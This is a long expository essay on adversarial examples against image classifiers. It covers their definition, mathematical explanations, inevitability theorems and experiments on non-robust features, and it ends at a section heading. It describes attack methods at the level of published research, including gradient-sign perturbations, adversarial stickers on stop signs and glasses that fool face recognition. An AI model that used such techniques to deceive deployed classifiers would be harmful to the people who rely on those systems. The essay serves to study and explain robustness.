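# Adversarial examples that fool AI systems but not people, and what they show about machine intelligence

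## What adversarial examples are and why they became evidence about intelligence

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system answer wrongly while people still judge it correctly. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from Google, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers changed the photograph's colour values by amounts too small for anyone to see, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (both figures appear in KDnuggets' *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks* (2019)).

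Goodfellow points out in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change to the panda image was smaller than the smallest difference in colour an ordinary image file can record, so the published picture of the altered panda is the same as the original. Only the network, which worked with more decimal places, received anything different. For more than ten years, researchers and philosophers have drawn conflicting conclusions about machine intelligence from failures like this one.

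### Classifiers, input values and confidence

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. The classifiers in this debate are mostly neural networks, which are large collections of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts those strengths until the network labels a great many examples correctly. Photographs for training usually come from ImageNet, whose standard training set holds about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories.

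The network receives a picture as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for the amounts of red, green and blue, and an ordinary file stores each amount as a whole number from 0 to 255. A picture 256 pixels square therefore comes to 196,608 input values. The network passes these through successive layers of arithmetic and produces a score between 0 and 1 for each category, with the scores adding up to 1. The category with the highest score is the network's answer, and engineers call that score its confidence.

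A classifier's confidence measures how far one category outscored the others on its list, so answers given with 99% confidence aren't necessarily right 99% of the time. Because the scores must add up to 1, the classifier gives an answer even for a picture of nothing in particular.

### The definition in symbols

Write x for the input values of an ordinary image, f(x) for the network's answer, y for the correct category and d for the perturbation, meaning the list of changes that the attacker adds. The network gets the original right, so f(x) = y. Then x + d is an adversarial example of size at most e if people still judge it to be y and

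f(x + d) ≠ y, with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every input value i.

The size condition, written ‖d‖∞ ≤ e, allows every value to change at once, but each by at most e. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer t and needs f(x + d) = t.

The limit e is often set to 8/255. Colour values are rescaled from a range of 0 to 255 to a range of 0 to 1, so this limit lets each value move up or down by eight steps of the original scale, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Most people notice nothing at a glance, though they may see some grain if they look closely at a patch of clear sky.

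The main purpose of the limit is to preserve the image's true category, not to hide the change. Researchers test networks on thousands of altered images and cannot ask people to label each one, so they cap the perturbation and reuse the original's label, as Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. He says e should be as large as it can be without changing the true category. He also uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to show why the cap applies to each value separately. By ordinary straight-line distance, one 4 and one 9 in the collection are 2.83 apart, while a 4 covered in random speckle is 4.8 from its own clean version, although anyone can still read it. Measured by the largest change to any single pixel, the speckled 4 is only 0.3 from its clean version, while the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart.

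Researchers disagree about whether the definition should depend on human judgement. Goodfellow, who coined the term, has come to prefer a broader definition, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even if the change is large or the attack fails. He measures the mistake against the correct answer rather than human perception, since people fall for illusions too and a machine might one day be harder to fool than a person. This definition suits security research. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) keeps the human comparison and requires the input to look to a person like a valid one. Arguments about intelligence also need this comparison, because they depend on the contrast between machines and people.

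### How Szegedy and colleagues found the effect

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, dates the discovery of adversarial examples to 2011. In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, he recalls setting them aside for almost two years, until a colleague proposed a joint paper on odd properties of neural networks. Other contributors dropped out, and the paper, which appeared in late 2013, became mostly about adversarial examples. Battista Biggio and colleagues had published similar attacks earlier that year, work that Goodfellow describes as concurrent.

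Szegedy's group took a photograph that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong category, and searched for the smallest change to the image that would make the network choose that category. The search uses the gradient, which gives how much the network's error would rise or fall if each input value increased slightly. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes the procedure as testing which direction of change makes "cat" more probable for a picture of an aeroplane, then altering the picture slightly in that direction. In one set of the 2013 pictures, the network classified every altered photograph, including one of a dog, as "ostrich".

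The group had expected a network that copes well with new photographs to tolerate tiny changes too, because a tiny change cannot turn a dog into an ostrich. The damage came from the pattern of the change rather than its size. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), which the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote for a reading group, highlights a comparison on handwritten digits. Perturbations with a typical size of 0.063, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero, while larger random noise left it at 51%.

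More surprisingly, the examples often transferred, so an image built to fool one network also fooled others that had a different design or had trained on different photographs. This shared weakness was hard to explain as an accident of one network's training, and Goodfellow and colleagues soon proposed that it arose because networks respond to their inputs in too linear a way.

Adversarial examples attracted attention partly because of their timing. Goodfellow says in the 2018 lecture that before about 2013, object recognition systems usually made mistakes, so hardly anyone was interested in one more. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) recount in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that a network named AlexNet won the annual ImageNet contest in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner. Networks soon matched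 people on several benchmarks. But these benchmarks draw their test pictures from the same source as their training pictures, so a high score is evidence only about pictures of that sort, which don't include adversarial examples.

### Four kinds of input

Discussions of the subject often use "adversarial example" for very different kinds of images. In the panda example, the change to the image is invisible, so people's answer stays the same while the network's changes, which makes the contrast between them as clear as it can be.

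Fooling images are made from scratch rather than by altering a photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used a program that kept a stock of images, altered one at random, and saved the result whenever AlexNet gave it a higher score for some category than any earlier image. When the program altered pixels one by one, the images looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds, this version had found images for 45 categories that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence, though the median confidence across all 1,000 categories was 21.59%. A version that evolved regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

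People find these pictures meaningless, but the patterned ones often contain some feature of the category. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has the animal's orange and the blue of water. The same picture can also fool a different system. According to Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015), Dileep George, co-founder of an AI company, pointed an unrelated phone app at the wavy lines that AlexNet had classed as a starfish, and the app also returned "starfish".

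Fooling images fit the definition above only loosely, since they have no correct category for people to recognise. The right answer would be "none of these", which AlexNet could not give. Nguyen and colleagues retrained a digit-reading network with an extra category for fooling images, but a fresh run of the program produced new images that fooled it, even after many repetitions. Shalizi treats the two findings as the reverse of each other, since a network's answer can change when people see no difference in the image, and can stay the same when everything people would recognise has been removed.

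Patches and stickers are visible changes to a small part of an image. The attacker can alter that part as much as necessary, so a cap of 8/255 does not apply. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a stop sign with stickers that cause a network to read it as a different sign, and patterned glasses that led a face-recognition network to identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. People notice the stickers but still recognize the stop sign. Buckner adds that smoothing or rotating the picture defeats some of the early invisible perturbations, including the panda's, but that added patches and nonsense images have proved harder to counter. Some perturbations are more robust. OpenAI describes a perturbed photograph of a washing machine that a classifier still labelled "safe" after someone had printed it on plain paper and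 photographed it with a phone.

A picture that is merely hard or ambiguous is not an adversarial example. The Nautilus article opens with office furniture that seems to stand behind the windows of a tower but is really a reflection from across the street. A network that reported desks there would be making a mistake that people make too. Goodfellow's lecture includes a borderline case, a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model labeled only "material". Goodfellow counts the picture as adversarial because he deliberately looked for a setting that would defeat the model. But his family could tell only that it was fruit, with apple as their best guess. When people also struggle with a picture, a model's failure on it is little evidence of a difference between them and the machine.

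### Three views and two questions

The deficit view holds that adversarial examples show that the systems they fool lack understanding or intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes this as a standard interpretation. On this view, anyone who understood what a panda is would still recognize one after an invisible change to the image, so a network that fails to do so must have been applying statistical rules by rote.

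Chilson and Schwitzgebel favour the alien view, that the same failures show an intelligence that works differently from ours. On this view, the network responds consistently to real patterns in the image that people cannot perceive, and its answers look absurd only by human standards.

On the overlap view, machine and human perception have more in common than these failures suggest. Buckner summarises the experimental evidence for this view. People guessed the labels that networks gave to meaningless images at rates well above chance, and perturbed images misled people who had little time to look.

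All three depend on a claim about people as well as one about machines. Goodfellow, writing for KDnuggets soon after the panda paper, thought the claim about people was settled. Adversarial examples transfer from network to network, so he argued that if brains made the same kind of mistake, the examples would transfer to us and we would experience them as optical illusions, which we don't. This is a good argument that brains don't fail in the same way and to the same degree as networks. But the examples could still influence people too slightly to change what they report after a proper look, and only an experiment on people could detect that.

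Critics sometimes conclude that a network fooled by adversarial examples "fails to model intelligence". This can mean that the network is a poor scientific model of human thought or that it is not intelligent, and evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other.

For Wichmann and Geirhos, a scientific model is a concrete instance of a theory, unlike a tool, which scientists use without assuming that it resembles what they study. A good model of human vision should predict people's answers, ideally including which pictures they get wrong, and help explain why they give those answers. By that standard, they judge today's networks "promising" but not yet adequate, even for quickly naming everyday objects. Adversarial examples are relevant to this judgment because each is a picture that the network answers differently from the people it is meant to predict.

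Whether the network is intelligent depends on what intelligence is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define it as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information, a definition that does not mention human beings. A critic who cites the panda example to show that the network lacks intelligence must also assume that an intelligent system would not make mistakes that people find ridiculous.

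Something can be intelligent without being a good model of the human mind, or the reverse. An octopus has a kind of intelligence but would be a poor model of human thought. Vision scientists predict how people see fine patterns using small sets of filters and a rule for adjusting contrast, and nobody thinks the filters are intelligent.

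## Mathematical explanations of why a tiny change can flip the answer

Most mathematical explanations of adversarial examples start from the large number of input values in an image. Even a colour photograph 32 pixels square has 3,072. Some explanations concern the arithmetic inside a network, where thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one. Others concern the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, where a random point lies surprisingly close to any region of moderate size.

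### The linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues began with the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each input value by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. A positive total means one category and a negative total means the other. Write w for the list of weights. The score of an altered image is then

w·(x + d) = w·x + w·d,

so the perturbation shifts the score by w·d, whatever the image. If no value may move by more than e, the attacker gets the largest shift by raising every value with a positive weight by e and lowering every value with a negative weight by e. With n input values and weights of average size m, the shift is e × m × n. The limit e stays the same as images get larger, but the shift grows with n.

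Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of 3,072 input values, with every weight either 0.05 or −0.05. Under the common limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, changing one value can shift the score by about 0.0016. If all 3,072 changes push the score in the same direction, the total shift is about 4.8. If the attacker instead moves each value up or down at random by the same amount, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.09. The aligned change is about 55 times as effective because the typical sum of random contributions grows only with the square root of their number.

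The usual formula for turning such a score into a confidence gives 88% for a score of 2. The random change moves that confidence by about one percentage point. The aligned change lowers the score to −2.8, which gives 94% confidence in the wrong category. By a formula in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the attacker can change the score from 2 to −2 with only part of the allowance, by moving each value by 0.026, less than seven of the 255 steps.

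A deep network is more than one weighted sum, but for small changes its gradient plays the part of the weights. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient once and moves every input value by e in whichever direction raises the network's error:

d = e × sign(gradient of the error with respect to x).

The panda's perturbation came from this formula. On handwritten digits, with e at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the method made a linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the altered images and a deeper network misclassify 89.4%. The deeper network's average confidence in its mistakes was 97.6%. People can still read digits altered this much, as they can the speckled 4.

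The method takes a single step chosen as if the network were linear. Such a step would often fail if the network's output curved sharply, so Goodfellow and colleagues took the method's success as evidence for their account. They also used the account to explain transfer. They argued that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change that fools one should fool the others. To test this, they gave a linear classifier digits that had been altered to fool the deep network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a third network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that linearity did not explain every shared mistake.

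That third network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. Networks of this type generalise poorly, though, and the researchers could not train deeper versions that both resisted attack and fitted the training data well. They suggested that whatever makes networks easy to train also leaves them open to these attacks.

Later work undermined the claim that networks are close to linear in the direction of an attack. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) devised a way to divide the line between two images into the exact segments on which a network is linear. They found that the claim was false for several networks. They also found that networks trained with the DiffAI defence were much closer to linear than ordinary ones, which doesn't fit well with a theory that blames too much linearity.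 *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) adds that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

Tanay and Griffin proposed a rival explanation in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). They argued that the boundary between two categories can tilt until it lies close to the images in directions along which real photographs hardly vary. Such a tilt would cause few errors on ordinary test pictures. The linear account still shows that small changes can add up to a large effect in even the simplest classifier, but it does not fully explain deep networks.

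### Distance to the nearest mistake

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point was on, a task in which the correct answer is never in doubt. The spheres had the same centre in 500 dimensions and radii of 1 and 1.3. After 50 million training points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

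The researchers then searched for mistakes along the surface of each sphere, so that moving a point could not change its correct label. On the inner sphere, they found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the experiment with fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no mistakes.

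They also proved a theorem that explains this. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. Those mistakes are farthest from everything else, on average, when they form a single round cap, like the ice around a pole. In three dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches only 11 degrees from the pole. In 500 dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a cap must come within about 6 degrees of the equator to cover 1%. A typical point is then only about 0.1 from a mistake.

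In general, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about z/√n, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean of a bell curve beyond which the tail's area equals the error rate. For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33. Even at an error rate of one in ten million, the average distance is at most about 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found distances close to the theorem's upper limit. On this task, even rare mistakes made the networks fragile, and the networks could become much more robust only by making fewer mistakes.

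One of the designs shows how a network can do well on a test without learning the rule. The network multiplied each squared coordinate by a learned number, added the results, and checked whether the total exceeded 1. To classify every point correctly, all 500 learned numbers had to lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most lay outside that range, yet the network made no mistakes on 20 million test points. The errors caused by the wrong numbers cancelled out at ordinary points, and the attacker looked for points where they did not. With unlimited training data, the same design learned correct values for all 500 numbers and had no adversarial examples.

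The theorem is about spheres, and Gilmer and colleagues doubted that it applied directly to photographs. For handwritten digits, they constructed an imaginary set of mistakes that covered 1% of the images but was an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had mistakes only 1.3 away. Geometry therefore allows a digit classifier to be about five times as robust at a similar error rate. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the same kind of limit on robustness from samples of real datasets and also concluded that geometry was not the only reason for networks' vulnerability.

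Adversarial examples can be avoided even on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect robust classifier that needs only a modest number of training points. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about 1.41 × r apart, so a new point's sphere can be identified from its distances to known points.

### The inevitability theorems

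Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a more general result, which does not depend on the classifier's error rate. They treated an image as a point in a cube with one dimension for each input value, and made three assumptions. The classifier gives every point in the cube a label, the category in question covers no more than half of the cube, and the category's images do not crowd together without limit. Take a random image from that category. The probability that the classifier either gets it wrong or gives a different label to some point within straight-line distance e is at least

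1 − U × exp(−2πe²) / (2πe).

Here U is the highest density of the category's images anywhere in the cube. It equals 1 if the images are spread evenly through the cube, as random noise is. For such images, a distance of 1 gives a probability of at least 99.97%. That distance is short in a cube of 3,072 dimensions, whose opposite corners are 55 apart. Changing every value by 8/255 moves an image a distance of 1.7.

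Photographs are very different from noise because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Suppose the photographs in a category used only half the range of each input value. U would then be at least 2 to the power of 3,072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until e reached about 18. For comparison, two images of random noise are only about 23 apart. The guarantee is also much weaker when the limit applies to each value separately, as it does in most experiments.

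Shafahi and colleagues argued that the variety of the images matters more than the number of dimensions. If each pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a block of four identical pixels, the number of input values quadruples. The straight-line distance between any two images doubles, and so does the smallest perturbation that could defeat every possible classifier, so the task is no harder than before. They then compared enlarged digits, with 3,136 input values each, to photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 3,072 values per image. Both tasks had ten categories, but networks trained on the photographs were far easier to fool. They called the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how a change is measured.

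### Why the theorems need not condemn human vision

These theorems apply to any rule that sorts images into categories, not just to neural networks, so if they made every such rule fragile, human vision would be fragile too. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) started from this conflict in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They treated people as a classifier that is robust, though not perfectly so, and asked what photographs must be like for such a classifier to exist.

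They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if nearly all the images of at least one category lie in a tiny part of the region that the classifier assigns to it. For images rescaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1, that part is at most exp(−n × e) of the region. With 3,072 values and a perturbation of length 0.01, this is about 5 parts in 100 trillion. They also proved a partial converse, that a robust classifier exists if each category is concentrated in its own small region and these regions are far enough apart. In that case U is enormous, and the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues no longer applies.

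This resolves the conflict if photographs crowd together in separate regions. Pal and colleagues infer the crowding partly from the robustness of human vision, so their result is not independent proof that people are robust. Their result does show that the geometry does not prevent a classifier from being robust on photographs.

People also differ from the classifiers in the theorems because they can decline to answer. They do not have to call random noise a cat or a truck. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a classifier with a "don't know" option might leave most of the cube unlabelled and so escape their result, although an attacker could still push images into the unlabelled part.

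The definition of a mistake also matters. Shafahi and colleagues count any nearby point with a different label as an adversarial example, even if the change turns the picture into something else. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) separates this approach from theorems that begin with a region where the classifier's answer differs from the correct one. If people's considered judgement sets the correct answer, that judgement has no such region, so those theorems cannot apply to it. A person's judgement at a quick glance could still differ from their considered judgement, and mathematics does not rule out tiny changes that exploit the difference.

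Robust classifiers might also exist but be hard to learn. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed a task that a simple linear classifier can learn and for which a robust classifier exists. A few examples contain enough information to find the robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm can find it within a broad class that learns from statistics of the data. Human vision might have acquired its robustness another way, such as through evolution, but this is speculation because the task is artificial and the proof does not deal with brains.

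### How much of image space a network accepts

Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in 2014 that networks readily assign images to classes they don't belong to. When given 10,000 images of random noise, a digit-reading network assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with more than 50% confidence. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) turned this observation into a theory of adversarial examples in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. If the images that a network accepts as cats fill most of image space, any photograph of a dog must be close to one of them.

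They define a network's perceptual manifold for a category as the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to that category. In most of their experiments, "confidently" means with more than 90% confidence. To sample the set, they start with an image of random noise and use the gradient to change it step by step, keeping every value between 0 and 1, until the network's confidence passes 90%. They repeat this process up to a million times.

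They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure is the participation ratio, which uses the variance λ of the samples along each independent direction:

participation ratio = (sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²).

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 3. If nearly all the variation lies along one direction, the ratio is close to 1.

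The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 10 for the photographs in each category. The network had 94.78% accuracy on ordinary photographs and 0% robust accuracy. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch "exponential misalignment" because volume tends to grow exponentially with dimension. They present it as a small-scale case of the problem of aligning AI with people.

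To connect dimension with fragility, they worked out a simplified case in which the accepted images form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness. Each of these adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term covers the ellipsoid's own directions, and it is zero if the ellipsoid is large enough.

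Salvatore and colleagues chose radii between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19. The formula then gives a squared distance of about 510 for an ellipsoid of 10 dimensions and about 13 for one of 3,060. At the full 3,072 dimensions it gives about 11, although the paper's text gives about 50. Both figures are far below 510, but a perturbation that moves every value by 8/255 has a squared length of only 3, so the simplified case does not by itself explain why attacks of that size succeed.

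The theory predicts that more robust networks accept images from fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70%. They found that the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust networks. When the ratio was lower, the nearest accepted image the researchers could find was also farther from random noise.

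Some samples also became recognisable in a more robust network. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016 for its ten categories, and its samples all looked like noise. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, in categories where its ratios were 140, 133 and 80. These pictures are the most direct evidence for the theory, because people can see that the images the network assigns to a category have become more like those they would put there.

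### What the dimension comparison measures

The figure of 3,060 is largely due to the sampling method. Every sample starts as random noise, and a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops after a tiny change, and the sample is still almost entirely its original noise. The measurement therefore shows that a standard network will classify nearly any noise image as a cat after a slight adjustment, but not that typical members of the set look like noise, because the search finds only members close to its starting points. The method also partly creates the link between dimension and distance, since samples that have moved less keep more of the noise's dimensions.

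*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the 2026 study, found a different relationship between dimension and robustness. It took random flat slices through image space and searched each one for an image that the network would assign to a chosen category. The fewer dimensions a slice needs before the search succeeds, the more dimensions the category must have. This method also gave more than 3,000 dimensions for each CIFAR-10 category. But categories had more dimensions in networks that were more robust to random noise and other image damage, whereas the 2026 study found fewer dimensions in networks that resisted attacks. The two studies define dimension and robustness differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they do show that fewer dimensions don't always go with greater robustness.

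A larger problem is that Salvatore and colleagues compare everything a network accepts with a collection of natural photographs, which is much narrower than everything people would accept. People also recognise cats in line drawings, silhouettes, photographs with altered colours and pictures covered in speckle. The definition of an adversarial example even assumes that people see a cat in every image within 8/255 of a cat photograph, and those images vary in all 3,072 dimensions.

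Adding such images would raise the human participation ratio, though perhaps not by much, because changes of 8/255 are tiny compared with the differences between photographs. But if people can still name the object when the speckle varies as much in total as the photographs do, adding that speckle would raise the ratio from 10 to about 40. This is still far below 3,060, but the most robust networks' ratio of 250 would then be about 6 times the human one instead of 25 times. A fair comparison would require searching image space using people's answers, without the gradients that researchers can compute for a network.

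The standard network also had to choose among ten categories, with no way to answer "none of these". Salvatore and colleagues partly met this objection with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption and so has no fixed list of categories. Its accepted images had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528, and a caption of random letters gave much the same result. But they counted an image as accepted only if it scored at least 0.6, while real photographs typically score about 0.3 for simple captions such as "an image of a cat", so the set they measured leaves out most ordinary photographs of the thing described. The result shows that CLIP gives very high scores to noise, which is a serious fault, but the set is a poor guide to which images CLIP associates with cats.

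### What theory can say about machines and people

Goodfellow and colleagues drew a conclusion close to the deficit view. They said that classifiers had not learned the concepts behind the labels, and compared them to a Potemkin village, a false front that looks convincing on ordinary data. Gilmer's network, whose numbers were mostly wrong, fits that description because it got a perfect test score with a wrong rule. The linear arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion, as the worked example shows once it includes a person.

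Suppose a person also judged images by a weighted sum of 3,072 values, with weights of the same size as the network's. If the person's weights were identical to the network's, an attack on the network would shift both scores by 4.8. Both would change their answer, so the image would not count as an adversarial example. If the signs of the person's weights were unrelated to those of the network's, the attack would typically shift the person's score by only 0.09, and the person would still see the same category.

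In this second case, the person is no more robust than the network. An attacker who knew the person's weights could shift the person's score by 4.8 while hardly affecting the network's. The person looks more reliable only because the attacker targeted the network. An adversarial example therefore proves that the two respond to different things in the image, but we cannot tell from mathematics alone which of them responds to the right things, or whether an attack on a real person would work.

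## Experiments on what networks respond to in adversarial images

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, measured how often adversarial examples transfer between networks. The attack changed each input value of CIFAR-10 images by up to 8/255 to make a network choose a particular wrong category, and it fooled the first network 99.6% of the time. When Nakkiran gave the altered images to a second network of the same design, trained separately from different random starting weights, that network chose the attacker's category 52.1% of the time.

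A network that chose a wrong category at random for every image would choose the attacker's category only one time in nine, so the second network must share some of the first one's weaknesses. The forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares networks to hastily written programs, which have bugs wherever nobody tested them. But two programs written separately are unlikely to have the same bug.

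Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same adversarial image can fool different networks because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, but this leaves open why the weights are similar. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT proposed that the cause is in the photographs, which contain faint patterns that help predict the category, and that any network trained for accuracy will find these patterns.

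### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in it looks. Take two categories and let y be +1 for one and −1 for the other. The feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, so that its value tends to point to the correct category. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has picked the worst allowed perturbation d for every image:

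average of [ smallest value of y × f(x + d) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition. In *Malevolent Machine Learning* (Communications of the ACM), Ilyas gives a floppy ear as an example of a robust feature, since it still indicates a dog after any small change to the pixels. As an example of a non-robust feature, suppose certain pixels are brighter by 0.01 in pictures of cats and darker by 0.01 in those of dogs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody would notice this difference, but averaged over enough pixels it could separate the two animals almost perfectly. An attacker who may change each value by 8/255, or about 0.031, can turn the cat's +0.01 into −0.02.

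Ordinary training rewards a network only for correct answers, whether it gets them from the ear or the faint pattern. On this account, adversarial examples transfer because separately trained networks rely on the same patterns.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

To test whether the perturbations contain useful information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they then picked a target category, perturbed the image until the network assigned it to that category, and saved the altered image with the target category as its label. A picture that anyone would call a bird might therefore be labeled "cat". Finally, they trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

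The perturbations had a straight-line length of at most 0.5, less than a third of the length of a perturbation that changes every value in the image by 8/255. In one version of the experiment, where the researchers picked the target category at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original images and 10% for guessing.

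In the other version, the target was always the next category on the list, so every bird was labelled "cat" and every cat was labelled "deer". This is a harder test, because what people see in each image now always goes with the same wrong label. A network that learned to recognise cats by their visible shape would call them deer and score close to zero. The new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, and it gave the shifted answer for only 16.2%. On a collection of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine groups of animals, the accuracies were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with shifted ones. The CIFAR-10 results are easier to compare with guessing, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in the other collection.

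In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain why meaningless perturbations could not produce this result. If the original network gave a large weight to a pattern unrelated to cats, an attacker could make it answer "cat" by adding that pattern, and a new network trained on the altered images would learn that the pattern means "cat". But ordinary photographs of cats would not contain the pattern, so the new network would do no better than chance on them. To do better, it must have learned something from the perturbations that is also true of real photographs.

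Two checks support this reading. In the first, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a network trained to resist attack, and the new network learned from the shifted labels what a person would have learned. It gave the shifted answer for 65.5% of ordinary photographs and the correct one for 5.8%. In the second, they tested networks from the main experiment on CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs that other researchers collected later. Networks trained with random targets were 55% accurate and those trained with shifted targets were 44% accurate, so they had not merely learned peculiarities of the usual test set.

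The experiment also provides evidence about transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted images, which they had made by attacking a network called ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were fooled most often by adversarial examples made for ResNet-50. This is what one would expect if transfer depends on shared features, though five designs is a small sample.

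### Taking the non-robust features out of the data

If networks are fragile because their training images contain non-robust features, removing those features should make them less fragile. Nobody can list the features, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network that had already learned to ignore many of them. They produced it by adversarial training, which has two alternating steps. First, an attack alters a batch of training images to fool the network in its current state. It repeats a small gradient step, pulling the image back whenever it passes the size limit. Then the training program adjusts the network's weights so that it gives these altered images their correct labels. Because the weights have changed, the next batch needs a fresh attack. In symbols, training looks for the weights that minimise

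average of [ largest error on x + d, over all allowed d ].

Ilyas and colleagues used seven attack steps for each batch. Every attack step needs its own gradient, so this takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

They then used the robust network to rebuild the training set. For each image, say of a dog, they took an unrelated image from the set and changed it until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the dog. They labeled the rebuilt image "dog". It contained the features of the dog that the robust network used. Everything else came from an image chosen without regard to the label, so it could not help predict the label. They then trained an ordinary network on the rebuilt images, without any attacks.

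The table gives each network's accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs. Robust accuracy is the share of these photographs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried, which used perturbations of length 0.25 or 0.5.

| Training images and method | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.25 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
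| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Images rebuilt with the robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Images rebuilt with an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

In the control, shown in the last row, rebuilding the images with an ordinary network gave almost no robustness, so the improvement came from the robust network's choice of features rather than from the rebuilding. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no standard part of the training method is enough to explain adversarial examples, since the same method produced a much more robust network when only the images changed.

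But the rebuilt images gave the new network only part of the robust network's resistance. Ilyas and colleagues attribute some of this gap to the difference between rebuilt and ordinary photographs. When they attacked the new network on rebuilt test images, its robust accuracy at 0.25 was 62.49%.

### The replies in *Distill*

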